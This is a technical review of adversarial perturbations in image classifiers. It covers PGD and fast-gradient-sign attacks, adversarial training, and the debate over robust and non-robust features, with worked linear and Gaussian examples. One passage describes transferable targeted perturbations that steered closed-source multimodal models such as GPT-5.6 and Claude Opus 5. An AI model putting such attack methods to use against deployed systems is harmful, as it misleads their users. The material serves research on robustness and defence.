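# Why image classifiers respond to non-robust features, and what sets the direction of adversarial perturbations

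## Adversarial perturbations and what needs explaining

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier give a wrong answer. The best-studied perturbations change a photograph's pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference, but a neural network that had classified the photograph correctly now assigns it to another class. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered a series of photographs so that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled them all as ostriches.

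An adversarial perturbation has a size and a direction, which specifies which pixels change and in what proportion. Random changes of the same size rarely have any effect, so the effect depends mostly on the direction. Researchers disagree about why classifiers are sensitive along these directions. Some attribute the sensitivity to the images, some to the training procedure, and some to the way a network represents many features in few dimensions.

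### Images, losses and gradients

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel in each colour channel, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, which form a vector x, a point in 3,072-dimensional space. A perturbation δ is a vector with the same number of entries, and the attacked image is x + δ.

Much of the research relies on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs of that size showing ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Four other collections appear often: MNIST (handwritten digits in grey, 28 by 28 pixels, so 784 numbers each), Fashion-MNIST (clothing in the same format), SVHN (digits from photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (part of ImageNet, a very large photograph collection, regrouped into a few broad animal classes).

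The network turns x into one score per class, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The class with the highest probability is the answer. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) reviews the field using a geometric picture, in which the network divides the space of images into regions with different labels. The surface between these regions is the decision boundary, and an adversarial perturbation is a short step across it.

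The loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how wrong a network with weights θ is about an image x whose correct label is y. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to y. It is about 0.01 when that probability is 99%, and about 4.6 when it is 1%. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input instead. That gradient has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Backpropagation computes both gradients, so anyone who has a network's weights can find an attack direction with about as much computation as a training step.

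### The perturbation budget

Researchers usually measure the size of a perturbation δ by its ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm allowed. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses the usual budgets of 8/255 under ℓ∞ or 0.5 under ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 under ℓ∞ for ImageNet.

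Ordinary image files store each value as one of 256 brightness levels, so a limit of 8/255 lets each value shift by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. But all 3,072 values can shift that far at once. That change has an ℓ2 length of √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 limit for the same images.

### How an attack works

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, so it searches within the budget for the δ that maximizes L(θ, x + δ, y). A targeted attack chooses a wrong class t in advance and minimizes L(θ, x + δ, t) within the same budget.

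The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack that uses gradients alone. Under an ℓ∞ budget an untargeted attack runs like this:

1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and move every pixel value by a small fixed amount α in whichever direction raises the loss.
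3. Wherever a value has now moved more than ε from the original, pull it back to the limit. Then return to step 2.

Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, but the end points were far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees to one another. A single image therefore has many damaging directions, and anyone explaining "the" adversarial direction has to specify which one they mean.

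PGD is only a search, so it can miss a perturbation that exists. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, point out that a network may do well under attack because it is robust or because the attack is weak. Many evaluators therefore use AutoAttack, which runs a fixed set of four attacks one after another.

### Standard and adversarial training

Standard training fits a network to unperturbed, labelled images by minimising the average loss. Adversarial training alters the images as it goes. For each batch, PGD perturbs the images against the network in its current state, and the training step then lowers the loss on the perturbed images, which keep their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

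min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over images and labels. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training.

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under attack within the budget ε. Robust accuracy means little unless ε is stated. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 defended networks moved by at least five places in the ranking.

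Adversarial training makes classifiers more robust but lowers their accuracy on clean images. Among the 186 robust models that Bunzel surveyed, the most robust one for CIFAR-10 has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% at 8/255. The best standard classifier has a clean accuracy of 99.5%.

### Four facts to explain

Adversarial perturbations exist for almost every network that has had only standard training. Szegedy and colleagues found one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. Newer models are also vulnerable. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026), in *Dithering Defense*, attacked DINOv2, an image encoder that many systems reuse without retraining. With a classifier on top, it labelled 94.89% of test photographs correctly before the attack and 0.00% after 50 steps of PGD at ε = 3/255.

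*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that become partly robust when standard training continues long after test accuracy has levelled off. This weakens the rule but does not overturn it, because the MNIST test used a perturbation budget of 0.03, which is small for images made almost entirely of pure black and white.

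Adversarial perturbations look like noise to people. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a logistic regression model, one of the simplest classifiers, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. For this kind of model, the most damaging ℓ∞ perturbation has an exact formula. At ε = 0.25, this perturbation raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, but a person looking at it would not readily connect it with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

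Adversarial perturbations look like noise, but they can harm a classifier's accuracy far more than random noise does. In the MNIST experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, adversarial perturbations with an average distortion of 0.065 per pixel made one small network misclassify every image. Random Gaussian noise more than four times as strong made the same network misclassify only 4.3% of images.

Perturbations also transfer. One made against one network often fools another trained separately, even if the two share no training images. This still holds for the newest commercial systems. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), Jia, Qin and colleagues made targeted perturbations on openly available models, with a fairly generous budget of 16/255, and in August 2026 tested the images on versions of GPT-5.6,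 Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. On average, the models described the subject the attackers had chosen in 66.7% of cases.

Finally, perturbations computed for a robustly trained network tend to add something a person can recognise as belonging to the new class, whereas those for a standard network resemble static. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, cite several studies in which images optimised to steer a robust network also changed what people reported seeing.

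Robust classifiers match human vision only partly. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Seventeen robust classifiers that were not used to make the images agreed with the participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. These results support little more than the claim that robust classifiers' perturbations often look meaningful to people.

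### Rare pockets

Szegedy and colleagues suggested, without offering a full theory, that adversarial inputs occupy very low-probability pockets of input space. Test images almost never fall into these pockets, but the pockets are scattered so densely that nearly every image is close to one, much as every real number is close to rational numbers.

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) turns the analogy into a working classifier, which sorts numbers into positive and negative but gets every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random from a continuous range is almost certainly irrational, so the classifier scores perfectly on any test, yet every input has misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it. The example shows that such a classifier is possible, but the analogy doesn't explain why training would produce one.

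Goodfellow and colleagues found evidence against the idea of pockets. When they moved an image steadily along one adversarial direction, the network misclassified it over a long, unbroken stretch. They also tested the related idea that each network has accidental quirks that would average out across several networks. An ensemble of twelve networks still misclassified 91.1% of the MNIST digits perturbed against it. Neither idea easily explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since there is no reason for accidents of separate training runs to coincide.

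### The linearity argument

Szegedy and colleagues had attributed the pockets to the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

If a classifier's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, w·x, then adding a perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the score increases the most when every pixel value moves by the full ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, so δ = ε·sign(w). The increase is then ε‖w‖₁, where the ℓ1 norm ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

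With 3,072 weights of size 0.01 and ε = 0.03, the shift is 0.03 × 3,072 × 0.01 ≈ 0.92, although each pixel value contributes only 0.0003. For a fixed ε, the shift grows in proportion to the number of pixel values if the average size of the weights stays the same.

The same sum explains why random noise has little effect. If each value goes up or down by 0.03 with equal probability, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is 0.03 × 0.01 × √3,072 ≈ 0.017, about 55 times smaller than the adversarial shift.

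Whether a shift of 0.92 changes the answer depends on how far ahead the correct class was. In logistic regression, the shift multiplies the odds of the wrong class by about 2.5, which is enough to change the answer when the lead is small but not when it is 5. Larger images can also produce larger leads, so high dimension alone does not guarantee vulnerability.

Goodfellow and colleagues extended the argument to deep networks by noting that designers build them largely from linear or nearly linear parts, because such networks are easier to train. Near a given image, the gradient of the loss can therefore replace w, which gives the fast gradient sign method, δ = ε·sign(∇ₓL). This is equivalent to one large PGD step. At ε = 0.25, it made a multi-layer network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST test digits. The argument also accounts for transfer, because networks that learn the same task from similar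 data end up with similar weights, so a perturbation aligned with one network's weights is roughly aligned with another's.

The network is not literally linear between an image and its perturbed version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its gradient-sign counterpart usually lie in different linear pieces of the network, and that the network bends more often along the gradient-sign direction than along a random one. Mądry and colleagues found that strong perturbations align less with the initial gradient as the budget grows. The effects of many small pixel changes can still add up, because this requires the score to keep moving the same way over a short distance and can tolerate many small bends. But the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to the direction of larger perturbations.

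The more serious gap in the linearity argument is that it doesn't explain why training produces weights that look like noise. It derives the best perturbation from a given w, so the perturbation looks like noise because the weights do. It also doesn't explain why perturbations of robust networks look different, since adversarial training changes only the weights, not the number of pixels or the near-linear parts.

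Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) start from this gap in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They observe that earlier work tended to treat adversarial perturbations as aberrations produced by high dimension or by chance patterns in the training set. They propose that the data contain patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse, and that the weights have the values they do because using these patterns helps to classify ordinary images.

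## Useful, robust and non-robust features in linear classifiers

Testing the proposal of Ilyas and colleagues requires an exact definition of a predictive but fragile pattern. They give one for problems with two classes, where the label y is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers are the best place to examine this definition because the effect of the worst perturbation has a short formula in them.

### The definitions

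Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. One feature might measure how furry the image looks, and another might be the brightness of a single pixel. They shift and rescale every feature so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. Otherwise, multiplying a feature by ten would make it seem ten times as informative.

The definitions depend on the product y·f(x), which is positive when the feature has the same sign as the label:

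- A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ.
- A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if E[min over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.
- A feature is useful but non-robust if it is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

When the two classes are equally common, E[y·f(x)] is the correlation between the feature and the label, so it lies between −1 and 1. In the second definition, the attacker knows each image and its label and picks the worst perturbation for that image. If the average under these perturbations is below zero, the feature points to the wrong class more than to the right one.

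A feature that is robust at one perturbation budget ε can therefore be non-robust at a larger one. Human perception is not part of the definitions, and it matters only because researchers choose budgets small enough that people don't notice the perturbations.

Recent work still uses these definitions with small changes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) lets a feature return several numbers. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) works with more than two classes, and counts a feature for one class as non-robust if the attack makes it correlate with another class.

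### Why ordinary training draws no distinction

Ilyas and colleagues model a classifier as a weighted vote of features. It computes b + Σ w_f·f(x), where w_f is the weight on feature f and b is a constant, and answers with the sign of the total. The simplest loss that falls as the vote agrees better with the label is

−E[ y·(b + Σ w_f·f(x)) ]

If the classes are equally common, the term with b averages to zero and the loss is −Σ w_f·ρ_f, where ρ_f = E[y·f(x)] is the usefulness of feature f. Raising w_f by a small amount lowers the loss by ρ_f times that amount. The loss doesn't depend on the worst perturbation, so the same increase in weight lowers it more for a non-robust feature with a usefulness of 0.7 than for a robust feature with a usefulness of 0.6.

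With the losses used in practice, such as cross-entropy, the best weight for a feature also depends on how much it overlaps with the other features. But these losses are computed only on unperturbed images, so they have no term that distinguishes robust features from non-robust ones.

Adversarial training penalizes large weights on non-robust features because it computes the loss after the attack. The definition of robustness allows a different δ for each feature, but the attacker must find a single δ that works against the weighted sum of all the features. A group of features can therefore be more robust together than their individual scores suggest.

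### One reliable feature against many weak ones

The distinction goes back to a simple model by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Each input consists of d + 1 numbers. The first, x₁, equals the label y with probability p (they suggest thinking of p as 0.95) and −y otherwise. Each of the other d numbers comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

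With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of any one of the weak numbers matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But their average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side. The sign of the average therefore matches the label 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for x₁.

An attacker who can change every number by up to ε = 2η = 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from each weak number. This moves each weak number's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, so their average has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The shift is small compared with each number's natural spread of 1. It is also too small to change the sign of x₁, which would take a shift of at least 1.

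As Ilyas and colleagues define the terms, the rescaled average has a usefulness of about 0.95 and a robust usefulness of about −0.95. The feature x₁ has a usefulness of 0.90 and a robust usefulness of about 0.84.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that every classifier faces this conflict. When an attacked input of class +1 has the correct x₁, its x₁ is +1 but its weak numbers look like those of class −1. An ordinary input of class −1 looks the same when its x₁ is wrong. A classifier has to give both inputs the same answer, so it must misclassify one of them. With p = 0.95, the attacked inputs of this kind are 19 times as common as the ordinary ones.

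A classifier with clean error rate e therefore has a robust accuracy of at most e·p/(1 − p), which is 19e here. For example, robust accuracy is at most 19% when clean accuracy is 99%, and at most 76% when clean accuracy is 96%. The bound also applies to non-linear classifiers, and more training data does not loosen it.

A second theorem compares two ways of training a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss penalises inputs that fall on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. When the weak features are slightly stronger (η of at least 4/√d), standard training gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives a classifier that uses only x₁, and its clean and robust accuracy both equal p.

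Adversarial training adds the ε‖w‖₁ term from the linearity argument to the loss, which makes zero the best weight for a weak number. Each unit of weight on such a number moves the score towards the correct class by η on average, but lets the attacker move it back by ε, which is at least 2η.

The conflict between accuracy and robustness is built into the model, which contains no feature that is both robust and more than 95% accurate. People seem able to recognise objects both accurately and robustly, which suggests that real images contain better features. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, and that trained models may rely on non-robust features even where a perfect robust classifier exists.

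The same pattern appeared in real data, in linear classifiers trained to tell handwritten 5s from 7s in MNIST. In theory, at ε = 0.2 a pixel should help under attack only if E[y·xᵢ], the average product of its value and the label, has an absolute value of at least about 0.2. As predicted, adversarial training put no weight on pixels below this threshold, while standard training put weight even on pixels with hardly any correlation with the label. Robust accuracy on test images was 14.95% after standard training and 74.65% after adversarial training.

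Tsipras and colleagues then used standard training on only the most strongly correlated pixels. With few enough pixels, the resulting classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. Adding weaker pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness, as the model predicts.

Some of the weak correlations may have arisen by chance in a limited training set. In N tosses of a fair coin, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about √N, and a classifier can pick up similar chance imbalances among pixels. The MNIST weights alone don't show which of the weakly correlated pixels would predict the label in new images.

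### What makes a linear feature fragile

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out what the definitions imply for any linear feature. For images x with an average of zero, such a feature has the form

f(x) = aᵀx / ‖a‖Σ

where a is a vector of weights, Σ = E[xxᵀ], and ‖a‖Σ = √(aᵀΣa) is the typical size of aᵀx over the whole dataset. Dividing by it gives the feature a variance of 1. After a perturbation δ,

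y·f(x + δ) = y·f(x) + y·aᵀδ / ‖a‖Σ

The attacker controls only the last term. The budget allows −δ whenever it allows δ, so the label makes no difference to how far the attacker can push. The lowest value of aᵀδ within the budget is −ε‖a‖∗, where ‖a‖∗ is the dual norm of a, meaning the largest value of aᵀδ over all δ of norm 1. For an ℓ∞ budget the dual norm is the ℓ1 norm, and for an ℓ2 budget it is the ℓ2 norm. Taking the average gives

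robust usefulness = E[y·f(x)] − ε‖a‖∗ / ‖a‖Σ

The first term is the feature's ordinary usefulness. The second is the amount the attacker can subtract from it, which doesn't depend on the labels. Under an ℓ2 budget of ε, if a has length 1 and σ is the typical size of aᵀx, this amount is ε/σ, so the attacker can subtract more along directions in which images vary little. Usefulness can't exceed 1, so a direction with σ below ε is non-robust however well it predicts the label.

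Goh applied the formula to the truck and frog images in CIFAR-10, using the singular vectors of the data as features. These vectors are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the images vary along them. Patterns that alternate rapidly from pixel to pixel were less robust and less useful than smooth ones. This may partly explain why adversarial perturbations look like noise, since the images vary least along these rapidly alternating patterns. But no single direction in Goh's plot was both useful and non-robust, so Goh had to combine directions to build such features.

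### Pooled and contaminated features

Goh's first construction follows Tsipras and colleagues. It takes all the directions below some level of robustness, gives each a plus or minus sign so that it correlates positively with the label, and adds them up.

Suppose there are 100 uncorrelated directions, each with σ = 0.25 and a usefulness of 0.05. Their sum has a usefulness of 0.05 × √100 = 0.5. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, an attacker can reduce the usefulness of either a single direction or the sum by 0.5/0.25 = 2. The sum is ten times as useful as a single direction, but its robust usefulness is still 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. Goh considers this construction the closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

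The second construction mixes a robust, useful direction u with a fragile, useless direction v. The direction u has σ = 2 and a usefulness of 0.6, which an attacker with ε = 0.5 can reduce by 0.25, to 0.35. The direction v is perpendicular to u, has σ = 0.1, and is uncorrelated with both u and the label. The mixture a = u + 5v has a usefulness of 0.58, almost as high as u's, but the attacker can reduce it by 1.24, so its robust usefulness is −0.65.

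The mixture is a useful, non-robust feature by the definition, although all its information about the label comes from its robust part. The v part varies so little in real images that it hardly affects the score, but an attacker can push it far outside its normal range. Ilyas and colleagues wanted to describe predictive information that a small perturbation reverses, but here the perturbation barely changes the predictive part.

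In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept that their framework allows this case but argue that their experiments rule it out. In one experiment, they perturbed images towards a wrong class, labelled them with that class, and trained a new classifier on them. If the perturbations had changed only useless components, the new classifier would have learned to link the robust features to the wrong labels and failed on ordinary test images.

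Goh agrees that the experiments distinguish the two kinds of feature, and finds this surprising because the definition does not distinguish them. Goh says that finding a concise definition that does so is an open problem.

### Is the definition empty?

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, a comment mainly about experiments, Nakkiran (2019) makes the broader objection that the definition is vacuous because every data distribution has non-robust features under it. For every robust feature f, there is a non-robust feature f′ that has the same value on all the data.

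A feature can be any function, so it is easy to build a non-robust twin f′ of a useful feature f. Let f′ equal f on every image whose pixel values all lie on the 256 levels that image files use, and −f on every other image. The two features agree on every photograph, so they are equally useful. But changing one pixel of a photograph by a thousandth of a level flips the sign of f′. The classifier that gets every rational number wrong uses the same trick.

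Restricting the definition to simpler functions only partly helps. If the data vary in every direction, two different linear features can't have the same values on all the data, and Goh's formula then determines a feature's robustness from the data and the budget. But many datasets have directions with no variation, such as a corner pixel that is black in every image. Adding weight to that pixel doesn't change the feature's values on the data, but it lets an attacker change the feature by perturbing the pixel. This is Goh's contaminated feature with σ = 0 for the useless part, so the two objections are closely related.

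Engstrom and colleagues did not directly answer the charge of vacuity. They told Nakkiran that they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that such features exist and are at least partly responsible. They told Goh that they meant the framework to describe and predict their experiments, and that they left a more precise one to future research. Elsewhere in the responses, they say that a useful non-robust function may exist in the data without every model learning it, and that perhaps only certain architectures can.

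That last remark is a large concession to Nakkiran. If some non-robust feature always exists, its existence can't explain why a particular network is vulnerable. The claim has to be about the features networks actually learn, which the definition alone doesn't identify. The definition is more useful for measuring a given feature than for testing whether a dataset has fragile patterns.

### Two Gaussian classes

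Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a problem in which the data determine the features a classifier should use. Inputs of class y = ±1 come from a normal distribution with mean yμ and covariance matrix Σ, so the two classes differ only in their means, μ and −μ. (Here Σ is the covariance within one class, whereas Goh's matrix covers the whole dataset.) The most accurate classifier predicts the sign of μᵀΣ⁻¹x. Its weight vector, Σ⁻¹μ, is also the gradient of its score with respect to the input.

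Suppose inputs have two coordinates, with μ = (1, 0.2) and Σ = diag(1, 0.01). The first coordinate has a mean of ±1, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 1. The second has a mean of ±0.2, but its standard deviation is 0.1, so the classes overlap less along it. Each coordinate's weight is its entry in μ divided by its variance, which gives 1/1 = 1 for the first and 0.2/0.01 = 20 for the second.

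For a linear classifier with weights w, under an ℓ2 budget,

clean accuracy = Φ( wᵀμ / √(wᵀΣw) )

robust accuracy = Φ( (wᵀμ − ε‖w‖₂) / √(wᵀΣw) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With w = (1, 20), both wᵀμ and wᵀΣw equal 5, so clean accuracy is Φ(√5), or about 98.7%.

The distance from a class mean μ to the boundary is wᵀμ/‖w‖₂ = 5/√401 ≈ 0.25. The shortest shift from μ to the boundary is about (−0.012, −0.249), almost entirely along the second coordinate. Moving from μ straight towards the other class mean, the distance to the boundary is 1.02, about four times as far. The smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary is therefore at an angle of 76 degrees to the direction between the class means.

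At ε = 0.25, robust accuracy is about 50%. The table compares this classifier with three others.

| Classifier | Weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate on clean inputs | (1, 20) | 98.7% | 50% |
| Second coordinate only | (0, 1) | 97.7% | 31% |
| First coordinate only | (1, 0) | 84% | 77% |
| Most accurate under attack | (1, 1.17) | 89% | 80% |

By the formal definition, the first coordinate here is a robust feature, and the second is useful but non-robust. But a classifier that keeps a little weight on the second coordinate does better, both with and without an attack, than one that drops it.

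The weights in the last row come from a theorem that Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, restate from earlier work. It gives the most robust classifier in two steps:

1. Find the vector z within the budget that brings μ − z as close to zero as possible, with distance measured in standard deviations.
2. Build the ordinary classifier as if the class mean were μ − z, which gives the weights Σ⁻¹(μ − z).

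In the example, z is about (0.16, 0.19), which removes nearly all of the second coordinate's mean of 0.2 but only a sixth of the first coordinate's. No other classifier, linear or not, has higher robust accuracy on this problem. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) proves a version of this result for ℓ∞ attacks on classes of unequal size. The imbalance affects only the constant that the classifier adds to its score.

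Dan and colleagues also show that robustness depends on how a signal is spread across coordinates. Both of their examples have d coordinates, each with a variance of 1, and the best classifier makes fewer than one error in a hundred million clean inputs. One example puts the whole signal in a single coordinate, with a mean of 6. The other spreads it evenly, with a mean of 6/√d in every coordinate. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 6/√d can erase the spread-out signal completely, so no classifier does better than guessing. The same attacker can reduce the concentrated signal's mean of 6 by only 6/√d, which is about 0.1 when d = 3,072.

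### Three theorems about geometry

Ilyas and colleagues prove three theorems about the Gaussian problem, all of which compare two ways of measuring a shift. The attacker's budget limits the shift's ordinary length, but the classifier's score depends on the shift's Mahalanobis distance, which is its size relative to the spread of the data. In the worked example, a shift of 0.25 is a quarter of a standard deviation along the first coordinate and two and a half standard deviations along the second.

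The first theorem treats vulnerability as a mismatch between these two measures. It gives the extra loss caused by an attacker who has no fixed budget but incurs a penalty, weighted by C, for larger perturbations. For a fixed total variance, the extra loss is smallest when the data vary equally in every direction, so that the two measures agree up to a constant factor. With C = 200, the extra loss is about 3.01 when the variances are 1 and 0.01, and about 0.04 when both are 0.505.

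According to the second theorem, robust training blends the two measures. The model still learns the true mean μ, but it replaces each variance s with a larger one:

s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4)

A larger budget gives a smaller λ. At λ = 10, a variance of 1 becomes 1.19, and a variance of 0.01 becomes 0.137, nearly 14 times as large. The model therefore weights the fragile coordinate as if it were much noisier than it is, and the ratio of the weights changes from 1:20 to about 1:1.74.

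According to the third theorem, this change turns the gradient towards the line between the class means. In the example, the angle between the gradient and this line falls from 76 degrees to 49. This may be one reason why perturbations of robust networks look more meaningful than those of standard ones, since an attacker who follows the gradient moves the input more directly towards the other class.

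The theorem guarantees an improvement only for the worst possible μ. With more than two coordinates, the gradient can turn away from the line between the means for some μ. The cosine of the worst-case angle is 2√κ/(1 + κ), where κ is the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest. For κ = 100 the angle is about 79 degrees, so the worked example is close to the worst case. After blending at λ = 10, κ is 8.7 and the worst-case angle is about 53 degrees.

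These theorems are also limited because their loss measures how well a normal distribution fits the inputs of a class, not how often the classifier is wrong. An attacker raises this loss by pushing each input further from its class mean, on whichever side it already lies, which sometimes moves the input away from the decision boundary. The second and third theorems also hold only for small budgets, and they limit the average squared size of the perturbations instead of the size of each one. The theorem restated by Dan and colleagues deals with classification errors directly. In the worked example it has a similar effect, cutting the weight on the second coordinate and turning the gradient towards the line between the means, to an angle of 38 degrees.

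### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

In both the Tsipras model and the Gaussian example, making the classifier robust lowers its clean accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues point out that non-robust features don't always cause this trade-off. They illustrate this with a two-dimensional problem in which one boundary separates the classes perfectly and withstands every allowed perturbation. Standard training finds a different boundary, which is equally accurate but not robust because it uses a second coordinate that also predicts the label. Only adversarial training removes the classifier's dependence on that coordinate.

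In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) find both situations within one model. They study linear classifiers in the limit where the numbers of inputs and dimensions grow together. The features are grouped into blocks, each with its own variance, importance for the label, exposure to attack and level of protection during training. They measure usefulness and robustness as Ilyas and colleagues do, but without the rescaling.

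If all the features belong to a single block, the choice of adversarial training makes no difference when there is plenty of data. It does matter when there are several blocks. Defending some directions of attack then lowers clean accuracy, while defending others does not. Tanner and colleagues also derive conditions under which protecting the non-robust features during training helps, and find that protecting all features equally is an effective defence.

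## Experiments that train on non-robust features alone

A short formula gives the usefulness and robustness of linear features, but researchers have no such formula for sorting the features inside a deep network. Ilyas and colleagues instead edited the training images of CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet to make new versions in which only some features still predicted the label. They ran standard training on each version and tested the resulting classifiers on the original test images. One version keeps mainly robust features, and two others keep, as far as possible, only non-robust ones.

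### The robustified set

A network's penultimate layer is the last one before the class scores. Its activations, g(x), are a list of numbers, and each class score is a weighted sum of them, so they correspond to the features in the weighted-vote model. Ilyas and colleagues started with a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, which they had adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. They then rebuilt every CIFAR-10 training image x in three steps:

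1. Pick another training image x₀ at random, whatever its class.
2. Change the pixels of x₀ by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, so that its activations in the robust network move as close as possible to g(x).
3. Save the result with the label of x.

Suppose x shows a ship and x₀ shows a frog. The rebuilt image produces nearly the same activations in the robust network as the ship does. Whatever remains of the frog doesn't help predict the label, because the starting images for ships come from all ten classes. The method assumes that the descent leaves unchanged any feature that the robust network doesn't use. Ilyas and colleagues couldn't enforce this because they had no access to those features.

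A control experiment repeated the procedure with the activations of a standard network. The control images look more like their starting images than like the images they replace, so many of them seem mislabeled. The table gives accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test images, with ℓ2 budgets for the attacks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
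| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The last two rows differ only in the network that supplied the activations, so the rebuilding procedure doesn't produce robustness by itself. The results were similar when the new classifier had a different architecture from that network, which means the images don't just encode the network's weights.

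Ilyas and colleagues also started from random noise instead of a training image. The robustified version worked about as well as before, with 84.10% clean accuracy and 29.40% robust accuracy at ε = 0.5. Clean accuracy on the control version fell to 45.60%, perhaps because images built from noise differ too much from the test photographs.

Training on robustified images gave much less robustness than adversarial training. Part of the shortfall comes from the difference between robustified and ordinary images. At ε = 0.25, the classifier's robust accuracy was 77.33% on the robustified images it had trained on, 62.49% on test images robustified the same way, and about 48% on ordinary test images.

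### How much of the robustness is real

To check that a weak attack was not inflating robust accuracy, Ilyas and colleagues ran PGD for up to 2,500 steps and tried a second attack with a different loss. Robust accuracy at ε = 0.25 levelled off at about 48%.

Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, got a much less favourable result. They trained four convolutional networks on the robustified images that Ilyas and colleagues released, and attacked them with PGD and AutoAttack. At an ℓ2 budget of about 0.5, the simplest network had a robust accuracy of 63.73% under PGD but only 0.47% under AutoAttack. The best of the four had 6.94% under AutoAttack. At half that budget, the four networks' robust accuracy was between 7% and 26%.

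Their explanation is that the networks were overconfident, assigning extremely high probabilities to their answers on nearly all test images. When the probability of the correct class is almost exactly 1, the cross-entropy loss is nearly flat, so its gradient provides very little guidance for PGD. Results from the separate attacks in AutoAttack support this explanation. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the attack that follows the cross-entropy gradient left the simplest network with 60.02% accuracy. An attack whose loss does not depend on the overall scale of the scores reduced accuracy to 0.00%, and one that uses no gradients reduced it to 0.07%.

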